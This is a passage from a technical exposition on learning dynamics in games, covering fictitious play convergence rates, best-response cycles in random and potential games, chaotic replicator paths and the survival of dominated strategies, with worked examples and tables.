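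Convergence to the Nash equilibrium also generally depends on keeping old payoffs in the total at full weight. If every payoff's weight fades as e^(−τ), the path in a strictly contractive game with a symmetric matrix converges exponentially fast to the rest point of the logit rule with noise level 1, which is generally not the Nash equilibrium.

### Supermodular games

In a supermodular game, the strategies are ordered, such as by level of effort, and each strategy gains relative to the one just below it when others move to higher strategies. The stag hunt is an example if we rank stag above hare, because stag's advantage, 4x − 3, rises with the share hunting stag.

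Sandholm gives the example of traders who search for partners and find them more easily when others search hard. Suppose each trader chooses effort 1, 2 or 3 and receives that effort times the average effort, minus 0, 1.5 or 4 respectively. Effort 1 is the best response when the average is below 1.5, effort 3 when it is above 2.5, and effort 2 in between. All three pure states are therefore equilibria, with payoffs of 1, 2.5 and 5. Under the best-response dynamic, average effort moves straight towards the current best response. A population with an average of 1.4 ends up in the worst equilibrium, and one with an average of 1.6 ends up in the middle one.

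When payoffs are more complicated, convergence proofs can use the order of the strategies instead of a Lyapunov function. One state ranks above another if, for every strategy, a larger share of the population uses something higher. Higher states lead to higher best responses, and Krishna used this in 1992 to prove that fictitious play converges. Hofbauer and Sandholm extended the idea in 2002 to smoothed best-response dynamics such as the logit. Under these dynamics, a population that starts above another stays above it. So if a path is ever above its position a time T earlier, the same is true at every later moment, and the path cannot cycle. By a general theorem of Hirsch on such systems, almost every path converges to a rest point. The exceptions include paths that start on the boundary between two basins of attraction.

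The replicator dynamic preserves a stricter order, based on the ratios of neighbouring shares. The log ratio of strategy *i* + 1 to strategy *i* grows at a rate equal to the payoff difference u₍ᵢ₊₁₎ − uᵢ, which is larger when all these ratios are larger. A path on which all the ratios rise at first therefore converges. Hirsch's theorem doesn't directly cover the remaining paths, because it requires paths to stay bounded and the log ratios go to infinity as a path approaches a pure equilibrium.

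### When one player has only two actions

The best-response dynamic also converges in two-player games in which one player has two actions and the other has any number. The results above already cover two-by-two games without a dominated action, since these are rescaled partnership or zero-sum games. Hofbauer and Sigmund credit Sela with the two-by-three case and Berger with the general case.

Games in which one player has two actions and the other has more remain manageable because the two-action player's state is a single number. Each of the opponent's payoffs is linear in that number, so the opponent's best responses change in a fixed order as that number rises. This order disappears when both players have three actions, and Lloyd Shapley found a game of that size in which fictitious play cycles. The replicator dynamic can fail to converge even when both players have two actions, since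 it circles in matching pennies.

Whether discrete fictitious play converges can depend on how ties are broken. Miyasawa proved in 1961 that it converges in two-by-two games under one particular tie-breaking rule. Moon recounts that Monderer and Sela found a two-by-two game in which it fails to converge under another rule. If the payoffs are nondegenerate, which excludes certain exact ties, fictitious play converges in two-by-two and two-by-*n* games under any tie-breaking rule.

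### How fast fictitious play converges in zero-sum games

Discrete fictitious play can overshoot ties, so it may close the gap V more slowly than the continuous version. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that it converges in every zero-sum game. Her proof implies that V shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/(m+n−2)) in an *m*-by-*n* game, whatever the tie-breaking rule. If each player has ten actions, halving that bound takes 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate is t^(−1/2). At that rate, halving V would take only four times as many rounds.

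Standard rock-paper-scissors converges at Karlin's rate. In *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, Wang (2025) works out the sequence of play when both players break ties in the same fixed order. They play one action once, the next three times, the next five times and so on. Because an action earns nothing against itself, the highest total payoff can rise only when the players switch. Each run is two rounds longer than the last, so the number of switches grows as √t, and so does the highest total. Dividing by *t* gives a gap of about 4/(3√t), or 0.044 after 900 rounds.

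*A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) disproved the version of the conjecture that allows any choice among tied actions. In its game, both players choose among *n* actions, and the row player gets 1 if the choices match and 0 otherwise. Total payoffs are whole numbers, so ties are common. Daskalakis and Pan varied the choice among tied actions from round to round so that V shrank only as t^(−1/n). Their construction places slow sequences for *n* − 1 actions inside a sequence for *n* actions.

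This slowness comes from how ties are broken. In *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (2019), Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono argued that Karlin's conjecture was imprecise about ties and that a more precise version was probably true. They proved the t^(−1/2) rate for games with positive payoffs on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, including Daskalakis and Pan's game, if each player breaks ties by a fixed ranking. In 2025, Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved the same rate for generalised rock-paper-scissors games when both players start alike and use the same tie-breaking rule.

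Wang then disproved the weaker conjecture with a ten-by-ten game in which no ties occur after the first round. The game links three copies of rock-paper-scissors. In the *k*th phase, play stays in one copy for on the order of *k*² rounds, then moves to the next. The links undo the relative progress made in the other copies, so each phase raises the highest total payoff almost as much as if the players had just started. After *k* phases, the total is of order *k*² and the number of rounds is of order *k*³, so the gap is of order 1/*k*, or *t*^(−1/3) after *t* rounds.

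*Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* turns this idea into a recursion. Each step adds actions that let play repeat long stretches of the smaller game and then reset the relative scores. For every integer *k* ≥ 2, the recursion produces a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap shrinks as t^(−1/k). Both players must begin with a prescribed action, and every later best response is unique. The paper includes a computer-checked proof.

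| Source | Zero-sum game | Size of the gap | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robinson** | Any *m*-by-*n* game | At most order t^(−1/(m+n−2)) | Any rule |
| **Daskalakis and Pan** | Matching one of *n* actions | Order t^(−1/n) | Chosen to slow convergence |
| **Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono** | Positive diagonal payoffs | At most order t^(−1/2) | Fixed ranking for each player |
| **Wang** | One ten-by-ten game | Order t^(−1/3) | None after the first round |
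| ***Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence*** | (k + 1)² − 5 actions each | Order t^(−1/k) | None after the first round |

No single power of *t* therefore bounds the gap in all zero-sum games, even without ties. Ignoring constants, reducing the gap to 0.01 takes about 10,000 rounds at Karlin's rate, a million in Wang's game and 100 million in the 20-action game with *k* = 4. These games were specially built, though. Daskalakis and Pan's simulations with randomly drawn payoffs suggested Karlin's rate, but which features of a game guarantee it is still unknown.

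### Slow convergence in potential games

Fictitious play converges in potential games too, but it can take much longer to get there. Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, arrange the payoffs in a spiral. Both players receive the number shown:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **B** | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
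| **C** | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| **D** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The only equilibrium is the cell with payoff 7. If play starts at the cell with payoff 1, it has to pass through 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. At each stage, one player could gain 1 per round by switching, but the better action starts with a cumulative payoff of zero and has to catch up with the current action's total. By direct calculation, the players first reach 7 between rounds 553 and 1,026, depending on how they break ties. Panageas and colleagues prove that when each player has *n* actions, the number of rounds grows at least as fast as 4ⁿ((n/2 − 2)!)⁴ under any tie-breaking rule. The expected delay is still super-exponential if the starting cell is random.

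Much of this delay comes from weighting the whole past equally. Two populations that follow the best-response dynamic from the same cell take the same route, but make the last turn towards the equilibrium after ln 552 (about 6.3) units of time.

Exponential weights, the discrete relative of the replicator dynamic, can be delayed in the same way. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games*, study a family of rules that includes it. They add a row and a column to the spiral so that players who start with equal probabilities on all actions move to its outer end. Reaching even an approximate equilibrium can then take a number of rounds exponential in *m* log *m*, where *m* is the number of actions, because an action that has fallen far behind in total payoff takes a long time to recover. This holds for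 a constant step size and for steps that shrink more slowly than 1/*t*. If the steps are small and constant, the potential never falls during this time.

More players can make fictitious play even slower. Anagnostides and colleagues construct a game in which *n* players have two actions each and all receive the same payoff. Play starts at one end of a long path of action profiles, where neighboring profiles differ in one player's action and no single switch skips ahead. The path is exponentially long in *n*, and fictitious play takes doubly exponential time to reach its end, of order at least 2^(2ⁿ), however the players break ties.

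## How often does step-by-step best response reach a pure equilibrium?

The best-response graph shows every path that play can take when players switch one at a time between pure actions. It has one point for each of the finitely many action profiles. An arrow runs from one profile to another if a single player can get there by switching to a best response that gives them a strictly higher payoff than their current action. A sink is a point with no outgoing arrows. At a sink, no player can gain by switching, so the sinks are exactly the pure Nash equilibria.

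The graph of the two-player stag hunt has four points. Arrows run from each mismatched profile to both all-stag and all-hare, which are the sinks. In matching pennies, one player wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ, so the graph's four arrows form a cycle and there is no sink.

### Potential games and the number of steps

In a finite potential game, the potential is a function of the action profile that rises whenever a player switches to an action that raises their own payoff. It therefore rises along every arrow, which rules out cycles, as in continuous time. Because there are finitely many profiles, every path must end, and it can end only at a sink. Alternating best response therefore reaches a pure equilibrium from every start. The same is true with any number of players and any order of moves, provided that everyone who can gain eventually gets a turn. Monderer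 and Shapley published this argument in 1996. It requires only that each switch raise the player's payoff, so it also covers players who switch to a better action that isn't the best one.

Rosenthal's congestion games of 1973 are the standard example. Each driver picks a route, and the delay on a road depends on how many drivers use it. For each road with *k* users, we can add up the delays it would have with one user, two users, and so on up to *k*. When one driver switches route, the total of these sums over all roads changes by exactly the change in that driver's journey time, so the negative of this total is a potential.

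The proof shows only that the number of moves is less than the number of profiles, which is 2²⁰, or about a million, for twenty drivers with two routes each. The bound is much smaller if each route is a single road. In that case, we can replace each delay with its rank among all the delays that any road could impose with any number of users, without changing any driver's preference between roads. With *n* drivers and *r* roads, there are at most *nr* ranks, so the total is now a whole number no larger than *n*²*r*, and each move lowers it by at least 1. Twenty drivers choosing between two roads therefore settle within 800 moves.

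This shortcut fails when a route combines several roads, because total rank can order two routes differently from total delay. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar proved in 2004 that some congestion games have starting profiles from which every best-response path is exponentially long. They also proved that a fast method for finding a pure equilibrium in every congestion game would give a fast method for every problem in the class PLS, which consists of searches for a solution that no small change can improve.

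### When only some paths lead to equilibrium

A game can have best-response cycles and also have paths that lead out of them to a sink. A game is weakly acyclic if, from every profile, at least one best-response path leads to a sink. It is connected if it has a sink and every profile that is not a sink can reach every sink. According to *Schedulers, Potentials and Weak Potentials in Weakly Acyclic Games*, a game is weakly acyclic if and only if it has a weak potential, a function that rises along some path to equilibrium but not necessarily along every path.

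The following game has a pure equilibrium but is not weakly acyclic. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **B** | 0, 2 | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **C** | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 3, 3 |

The only pure equilibrium is for both players to choose C, which gives each of them more than any other cell does. But with only A and B, the game is matching pennies, so if play starts in one of the four top-left cells, best responses cycle through them forever. If row starts on A and column on C, the outcome depends on who moves first. Row would switch to C and reach the equilibrium, while column would switch to B and enter the cycle.

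Under best response with inertia, each player independently reconsiders with some fixed probability in each period. Those who reconsider best-respond to the previous period's actions, and the rest repeat their own. This rule reaches a pure equilibrium with probability one in every weakly acyclic game. Suppose there are *n* players, each reconsiders with probability one-half, and from every profile some path of at most *L* best-response moves leads to equilibrium. Play follows the next move on that path if only the player due to move reconsiders, which has probability 2^(−n). Play therefore reaches equilibrium within *L* periods with probability at least q = 2^(−nL), regardless of what happened earlier. The probability that play has not reached equilibrium after *k* stretches of *L* periods is at most (1 − q)^k, which goes to zero as *k* grows.

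Hart and Mas-Colell showed that no rule based only on a player's own payoffs and the last period's actions reaches a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. But the games where best response with inertia fails to reach one could be rare.

### Two players with random payoffs

To study typical games, theorists draw every payoff independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and all patterns of best responses are equally likely. With two players and *n* actions each, a given profile is an equilibrium with probability 1/n², because each action must be the best of *n* replies to the other. There are n² profiles, so the average number of pure equilibria is exactly one. About 37 per cent of large games drawn this way have none.

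Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, draw an arrow from each action to the opponent's best reply. Every action has one outgoing arrow, so paths that meet stay together, and every start leads into a single cycle. A pure equilibrium is the shortest kind of cycle, in which two actions point to each other. The expected number of cycles that use ℓ actions of each player is about

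(1/ℓ)e^(−ℓ²/n).

For small ℓ, there are about n^(2ℓ)/ℓ possible cycles, and each occurs with probability n^(−2ℓ). Summing over ℓ gives an expected total of about ½ ln *n* cycles, including the equilibria. The longest cycle has length of order √n. If each player has 10,000 actions, there are about 4.9 cycles on average, of which only one is an equilibrium.

The chance of reaching that equilibrium is small in large games. Each new best reply completes an equilibrium with probability 1/n, but a longer path is more likely to return to an action already used. This typically happens after order √n moves, so the chance of ending at an equilibrium is of order 1/√n. Heinrich and colleagues prove that it is close to √(π/n) when n is large. Their exact formula gives 48 per cent for 10 actions, 17 per cent for 100 and 5.5 per cent for 1,000. Only some of the failures occur in games that have no pure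 equilibrium.

Karelas and colleagues also compare games in which the two players' payoffs are related:

| Payoffs | Average number of pure equilibria | Average number of cycles, including equilibria | Longest cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent** | 1 | About ½ ln *n* | Order √n |
| **Symmetric game** | 2 − 1/n | About ¾ ln *n* | Order √n |
| **Zero-sum** | (n!)²/(2n − 1)! | About ½ ln *n* | Order √n |
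| **Common interest** | n²/(2n − 1) | n²/(2n − 1) | Equilibria only |

With 10 actions per player, only about one random zero-sum game in 9,200 has a pure equilibrium. In a common-interest game with *n* actions per player, both players receive the same payoff, so a cell is an equilibrium if its payoff is the largest of the 2*n* − 1 in its row and column. On average, about *n*/2 cells meet this condition. Best-response paths to them are short, because the expected number of chains of *k* successive best replies is about 2*n*/*k*!. With 10,000 actions per player, this number falls below one at *k* = 8, whereas some specially built potential games have exponentially long paths.

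In large games, even a little common interest makes best response very likely to reach a pure equilibrium. Karelas and colleagues cite a theorem of Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini for games in which the two payoffs in each cell are equal with probability *p* and independent otherwise. For any fixed *p* above zero, the probability that best response reaches a pure equilibrium approaches one as the number of actions *n* grows. The first best reply lands on a shared payoff with probability *p*. That payoff is the largest in its row or column, and about half the time it is also the largest in the other line through the cell, which makes the cell an equilibrium. The chance of landing on an equilibrium therefore does not shrink as *n* grows.

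### Why a better response can beat the best one

Players with independent payoffs can also escape cycles if they accept a better action instead of always choosing the best one. *When "Better" is better than "Best"* (Amiet, Collevecchio and Hamza, 2020) studies a rule in which a randomly chosen player switches at random to any action with a higher payoff than the current one. As the number of actions grows, this rule reaches a pure equilibrium in almost every two-player game that has one, while best response fails with probability approaching one.

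The three-action game above shows how a suboptimal switch can help players reach equilibrium. When both players choose A, column earns 0 and could switch to B for 2 or to C for 1. Under better response, column picks C half the time. Row then has an even chance of moving next, and row's only improvement is to switch to C, which reaches the equilibrium. Each attempt from the cycle therefore succeeds with probability 1/4, so the players eventually escape it.

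A set of profiles traps best responders if it contains the single best reply at each turn. To trap better responders, it must contain every improvement available to either player. With 10 actions each and independent payoffs, the expected number of four-profile traps is about 0.4 under best response. Under better response, the two profiles in each row or column of the trap must also give the player who moves along that line their two highest payoffs there, which lowers the expected number to about 1/16,200. Amiet and colleagues' proof also covers larger traps, showing that they are very unlikely in games that have a pure equilibrium.

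### Three or more players

Equilibria are much easier to reach under best response itself with three players than with two. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2023), in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, proved that all but a small fraction of games with a pure equilibrium are connected when there are many players relative to the number of actions. *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) fixes the number of players and lets the number of actions grow. Among games with a pure equilibrium, the fraction that is not connected then approaches 1 for two players, about 0.0132 for three and about 0.00002 for four.

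The difference comes from the number of routes into an equilibrium. A line is a set of profiles that differ only in one player's action, and every arrow within a line points to that player's best response. With *n* players, an equilibrium is the best response on all *n* of its lines. If each player has *k* actions, each of these lines contains *k* − 1 other profiles. Each of those profiles is the best response on any one of its *n* − 1 other lines with probability 1/*k*, so tracing the arrows backwards from a line leads to about *n* − 1 further lines on average.

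With two players, the average is one, and a branching process with that average is certain to die out, so only a small fraction of profiles can reach a given equilibrium. With three players, the average is two, and a process starting from one line dies out with probability 0.203. An equilibrium is hard to reach only if the processes from all three of its lines die out, which has probability 0.203³, or about 0.0084.

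Best response fails less often than the figure of 0.0132 suggests, because a game with one inaccessible equilibrium may have another that is accessible. Johnston and colleagues show that the numbers of accessible and inaccessible equilibria approach independent Poisson distributions. This implies that only about 0.5 per cent of three-player games with a pure equilibrium have no accessible one. In nearly all the rest, best response with inertia converges from every start. The fraction of games without any cycles goes to zero as the number of players or actions grows, but best response still usually converges because the cycles nearly always have exits when there are three or more players.

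### Whose turn it is

Even when there is a way out of a best-response cycle, players take it only if the right player moves at the right time. Suppose two players each show heads or tails, and a third chooses whether to continue or stop. While the third continues, the first player wants the coins to differ and the second wants them to match. If the third stops, the first prefers heads and the second prefers tails. The third prefers to continue when the coins match and to stop when they differ. The only pure equilibrium is heads, tails and stop.

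If the players move in the fixed order first, second, third, the second player always makes the coins match just before the third player's turn. The third player therefore always chooses to continue, and play cycles through the same four profiles forever. If the next player to move is chosen at random, the third player sometimes gets a turn while the coins differ and chooses to stop. The other two can then settle at the equilibrium. Heinrich and colleagues use a three-player game of this kind to illustrate how a fixed order can keep play from reaching an equilibrium.

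They also show that the effect is extreme in large random games. Let *q* be the smallest number of combinations of opponents' actions that any player can face. With *n* players in a fixed order, where *n* is at least three, the probability of reaching a pure equilibrium is at most

6n√(ln q)/√q.

For 30 players with two actions each, this probability is about 3.5 per cent. With random turns, it approaches 63 per cent, the share of games that have a pure equilibrium, as the number of players grows. Wiese and Heinrich (2021) found a similar effect in *The Frequency of Convergent Games under Best-Response Dynamics*. For any given number of pure equilibria, the frequency of games in which successive best responses converge goes to zero as players or actions are added.

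Heinrich and colleagues conjectured that random turns almost always lead to a pure equilibrium in large games with at least three players, provided one exists. Johnston and colleagues' later results imply that the success rate for exactly three players approaches about 99.5 per cent as the number of actions grows, a shortfall too small to show up clearly in the earlier simulations. With two players, the order doesn't affect the outcome, because a player who moves twice in a row has nothing to change the second time, so random turns only make the process take about twice as long.

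Random turns can also be slower with more players. In simulations of three-player games, Heinrich and colleagues drew a random sequence of turns and repeated it. Longer sequences reached equilibrium more often but took more steps when they did. They also cite a result by Durand and Gaujal that in potential games, where every order reaches equilibrium, a fixed order is the fastest on average.

### Simultaneous moves in potential games

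The guarantee for potential games requires players to move one at a time. Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025), in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, study simultaneous moves in games where the potential of each profile is drawn independently. They prove that two players with many actions almost always end up alternating between two profiles, neither of which is an equilibrium. With enough actions, this happens within 16 rounds with probability at least 99 per cent.

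With two players, simultaneous play consists of two separate chains of alternating best responses. Row's first action determines column's second, which determines row's third, and column's first action starts the other chain in the same way. Each chain leads to an equilibrium, as it must in a potential game, but there are so many equilibria that the two chains usually lead to different ones. The players then choose actions from different equilibria in every round. The two hunters who keep switching between stag and hare are the smallest example.

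With three or more players, each player's best response depends on the actions of several others, so play no longer splits into separate chains. In Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues' simulations, the probability of reaching an equilibrium rises towards one as the number of actions grows. They find the same pattern when payoffs are highly correlated but the game has no exact potential. There is no proof yet for three or more players.

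### Best-reply cycles and other learning rules

Best-reply cycles also help predict whether more gradual learning rules converge. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, simulated six rules in 1,000 random two-player games with 20 actions per player, from 100 starting points per game. The rules included fictitious play, the two-population replicator dynamic and reinforcement learning, in which players repeat actions that have done well. For each game, they divided the number of actions per player in cycles by the number in cycles or pure equilibria. A game with one pure equilibrium and one cycle using two actions of each player scores 2/3.

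When Pangallo and colleagues grouped games by their cycles and equilibria, this score accounted for more than 75 per cent of the weighted variation in how often each rule failed to converge. The replicator dynamic failed about as often as the score predicted. Fictitious play failed less often, because its frequencies can approach a mixed equilibrium. When rules failed to converge, their paths were often chaotic, and they did not simply follow the best-reply cycles. The researchers suggest that the cycles are a sign of more complicated payoffs that make learning difficult in general.

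The score is less reliable for a single game. It ignores the size of payoff differences, so it misses that a player who learns gradually may choose an action that pays 15 instead of 16 and escape a cycle that an exact best responder would never leave. Some apparent failures to converge may also be slow convergence, since for fictitious play Pangallo and colleagues checked only whether play had settled in the last fifth of 5,000 rounds.

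Competition makes cycles more common. With 10 actions each and a correlation of −0.7 between the two players' payoffs, only 2.7 per cent of games have no best-reply cycles. With 30 actions each and uncorrelated payoffs, 16 per cent have none. Pangallo and colleagues compare this approach with Robert May's work on randomly generated ecosystems. Large random ecosystems tend to be unstable, yet many large real ones have lasted a long time. Similarly, if people settle into equilibrium in large competitive games, the payoffs or the way people learn must differ from those in the random-game model. In traffic, for example, drivers compete for the same roads, but they share a common potential if delays depend only on the number of users.

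## What happens when play never settles?

In matching pennies, the row player wins 1 from the column player if the two coins match and loses 1 if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to show heads half the time. The replicator and best-response dynamics behave differently even in this small game.

### Matching pennies

Suppose each role has its own pool, and let x and y be the shares showing heads in the row and column pools. Heads earns a row player 2y − 1 and tails earns 1 − 2y, so the replicator equations are

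dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4y − 2) and dy/dt = y(1 − y)(2 − 4x).

When most column players show heads, heads spreads among the row players. Once most row players show heads, tails spreads among the column players, and so on. Because the game is zero-sum, the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) never changes, and every path other than the equilibrium itself is a closed loop. A small loop takes about 6.3 units of time, a loop where the shares peak at 90 per cent takes 8.0, and one where they peak at 99 per cent takes 12.1.

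Best-response paths spiral in to the equilibrium. Hofbauer and Sigmund point out that the Lyapunov function for zero-sum games is, in this game, |1 − 2x| + |1 − 2y|, the combined distance of the two pools from an even split. This distance therefore shrinks as e^(−t). If all row players start on heads and the column pool starts evenly split, column players switch to tails and row players follow. When the row pool reaches an even split, 25 per cent of column players still show heads, so the combined distance has halved. At the next three quarter-turns it is 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 of its original size.

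The difference comes from how long past success matters. Under the replicator dynamic, a coin that has earned well for a while has a large share, and it takes time to lose that share after it stops earning well. Under the best-response dynamic, the pool starts shifting to the other coin as soon as that coin pays more.

### Rock-paper-scissors with costly losses

In one-population rock-paper-scissors, let the winner gain *b*, the loser lose *a* and a tie pay nothing. The determinant of the payoff matrix is b³ − a³, so by Zeeman's theorem its sign decides what the replicator dynamic does. The product of the three shares shows why:

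d/dt ln(x₁x₂x₃) = ½(b − a)[(x₁ − x₂)² + (x₂ − x₃)² + (x₃ − x₁)²].

The product is largest when the shares are equal. The game is contractive if *b* is at least *a*. The population converges to equal shares if *b* is larger than *a*, and circles them if *b* equals *a*. If *a* is larger, the product falls and the path spirals out towards the boundary.

Hofbauer and Sigmund use *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.55 to illustrate an outward spiral. Near the equilibrium, each turn takes about 14 units of time and nearly triples the deviation. Later the population is almost all rock, then almost all paper, then almost all scissors. While nearly everyone plays rock, the share playing paper grows at rate 0.55 and the share playing scissors shrinks at rate 1. Scissors is therefore rarer when it starts to recover than paper was, and each stay near a corner lasts 1/0.55, or about 1.8, times as long as the one before.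 A stay of 100 units is followed ten stays later by one of about 40,000. Someone who observed only part of that stay would probably conclude that the population had settled.

Best-response paths in the same game approach the Shapley triangle, which lies inside the simplex. As in the earlier lopsided rock-paper-scissors game, the highest payoff always moves towards 0. Here everyone earns −0.15 at equal shares, so a path that starts nearby moves outwards until the highest payoff is 0.

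The triangle's corners are the states where two strategies tie at a payoff of 0. When paper and scissors tie, *b* times the rock share equals *a* times the scissors share, and *b* times the paper share equals *a* times the rock share. The shares of rock, paper and scissors are therefore in the ratio ab : a² : b². The other corners follow by symmetry:

| Best response changes from | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
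|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock to paper** | 54.0% | 16.3% | 29.7% |
| **Paper to scissors** | 29.7% | 54.0% | 16.3% |
| **Scissors to rock** | 16.3% | 29.7% | 54.0% |

The population takes ln(1/0.55), or about 0.6, units of time to travel along each side of the triangle, so it completes a circuit about every 1.8 units, without slowing down.

### Why averages of replicator paths follow the best-response dynamic

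The replicator path never comes near the Shapley triangle in the long run, but its time average does. Suppose all strategies start with equal shares. The log ratio of two shares is then the difference between the payoffs the two strategies have accumulated. Payoffs are linear in the shares, so by time *t* strategy *i* has accumulated *t* times uᵢ(z), its payoff against the average state z so far. This gives

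xᵢ(t) = e^(t·uᵢ(z))/Σ e^(t·uⱼ(z)),

which is the logit rule applied to the average state, with noise level 1/*t*. The average itself changes at the rate dz/dt = (x − z)/t, as the record does in continuous fictitious play. The average therefore follows continuous fictitious play with noise that fades away, and continuous fictitious play follows the paths of the best-response dynamic on a logarithmic clock. By *t* = 100, a strategy that does better by only 0.1 against the average state is already 22,000 times as common as its rival. Unequal starting shares add a constant to each log ratio, which matters less and less.

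Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat made this argument precise in 2009 by showing that the limit points of the time average form a set that best-response paths can travel through indefinitely, if we allow arbitrarily small jumps. In a zero-sum game, such a set contains only equilibria, which gives a second proof that time averages approach equilibrium in these games.

In rock-paper-scissors with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.55, the average keeps moving round the Shapley triangle. At the end of a long stay near all-paper, that stay makes up 45 per cent of all the time elapsed, and earlier stays near all-paper make up another 9 per cent, matching paper's 54 per cent share at the triangle's corner. The average doesn't settle over a longer period, because each new stay is long enough to move it again.

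### Shapley's game and chaos

Lloyd Shapley gave the first example of fictitious play failing to converge in 1964. Until then, as *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* recounts, many theorists had believed that learning justified the Nash equilibrium. Shapley's example was a class of three-by-three games defined by inequalities between payoffs. One version is

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
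| **A** | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **C** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The row player wants to match the column player, who wants to be one letter ahead. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses each of the three letters a third of the time and has an expected payoff of 1.

Suppose both players start with A under fictitious play and keep their current action when there is a tie. They play A against A once, A against B for 3 rounds, B against B for 9, B against C for 24 and C against C for 63. After these 100 rounds, the column player has chosen C 87 times. Each run is eventually about 2.5 times as long as the one before, and each action's frequency keeps swinging between about 2 and 85 per cent. Their payoffs total 3 in every round, compared with an expected 2 at equilibrium.

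In 1993 James Jordan found a similar cycle in a game with three players who have two actions each. The first player wants to match the second, the second wants to match the third, and the third wants to differ from the first. Play goes through six of the eight action profiles, and two of the three players get what they want in each one. At the equilibrium, each player gets what they want only half the time.

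Under the replicator dynamic, paths in both games approach the same six-step cycle on the boundary. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* proves more generally that a repeating sequence of pure profiles is stable under the replicator dynamic if and only if it is stable under the best-response dynamic. Whether the frequencies of play converge can depend on the cycle's length. Matching pennies has a four-step cycle, and when fictitious play follows a stable four-step cycle, its frequencies still converge to an equilibrium. Krishna and Sjöström showed that the frequencies do not converge if continuous fictitious play follows a longer cycle in a two-player game with an interior equilibrium.

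Play need not repeat. With three strategies in one population, the replicator dynamic has no isolated cycles, and any loops come in continuous families. With four strategies, according to Hofbauer and Sigmund, some examples have attracting cycles, and simulations show chaotic attractors. They also cite a chaotic attractor that Cowan constructed for the best-response dynamic in 1992. In 2002, Sato and colleagues found chaos under the two-population replicator dynamic in a zero-sum version of rock-paper-scissors, so shares can move chaotically even when their averages converge to equilibrium. Andrade and colleagues later showed that replicator paths in some two-player games can reproduce the Lorenz attractor, a standard example of chaos.

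### How dominated strategies can survive

Interior replicator paths eliminate strictly dominated strategies, and so does the best-response dynamic. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, showed that this depends on details of the two rules. They considered every rule that meets four conditions:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| **Continuity** | Small changes in payoffs or shares change the direction and speed of motion only slightly |
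| **Positive correlation** | Whenever the state is moving, strategies' growth rates correlate positively with their payoffs |
| **Nash stationarity** | The state can rest only at a Nash equilibrium |
| **Innovation** | Away from equilibrium, an unused strategy that is a best response gains users |

The best-response dynamic violates continuity because its direction jumps when strategies tie for best. The replicator dynamic violates the last two conditions because players cannot copy a strategy that nobody uses. For every rule that meets all four conditions, some game has a strictly dominated strategy whose share stays above a fixed positive level from most starting states.

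Hofbauer and Sandholm's proof uses a single game in which play keeps moving under all such rules. The game has three strategies, so its states form a triangle, and they draw two circles around the triangle's centre. Inside the inner circle, payoffs favour common strategies, which pushes the state outwards. Outside the outer circle, payoffs favour rare strategies, which pushes the state inwards. Between the circles, the favoured direction rotates gradually from outwards to inwards, so there is no equilibrium there. Under positive correlation, every path except the one that stays at the centre therefore enters the ring between the circles and never leaves it.

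They then add an identical twin of one strategy. As the state goes round the ring, that strategy and its twin are repeatedly best responses. By innovation, the twin would gain users if it had none, and they use this to show that its share stays away from zero. Finally, they lower the twin's payoff by a small amount *d* in every state. The twin is now strictly dominated, but by continuity the set that attracts the paths moves only slightly, so the twin survives.

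In such a game a dominated strategy is never the best choice, but it can be better than what many people are currently doing. A rule that rewards any improvement eventually leads everyone to a best response if the population settles, but if payoffs keep changing, people go on switching to strategies that are good but not best.

The rotating payoffs look contrived, but Hofbauer and Sandholm also calculated what happens in ordinary rock-paper-scissors with a win of 1, a loss of 2 and a weaker twin of scissors. They used two standard rules. Under the Brown–von Neumann–Nash rule, people switch to strategies that earn more than the population average. Under the Smith rule, they switch to strategies that earn more than their own. In both cases the rate is proportional to the difference. The table gives the largest payoff disadvantage at which the twin's share still repeatedly reaches each level:

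| Twin's share reaches | Brown–von Neumann–Nash | Smith |
|---|---|---|
| **10 per cent** | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| **5 per cent** | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| **1 per cent** | 0.22 | 0.66 |

A disadvantage of 0.66 is large in a game where a win is worth 1. The twin does better under the Smith rule because people who are losing badly with rock or paper will switch to it even when its payoff is below average.

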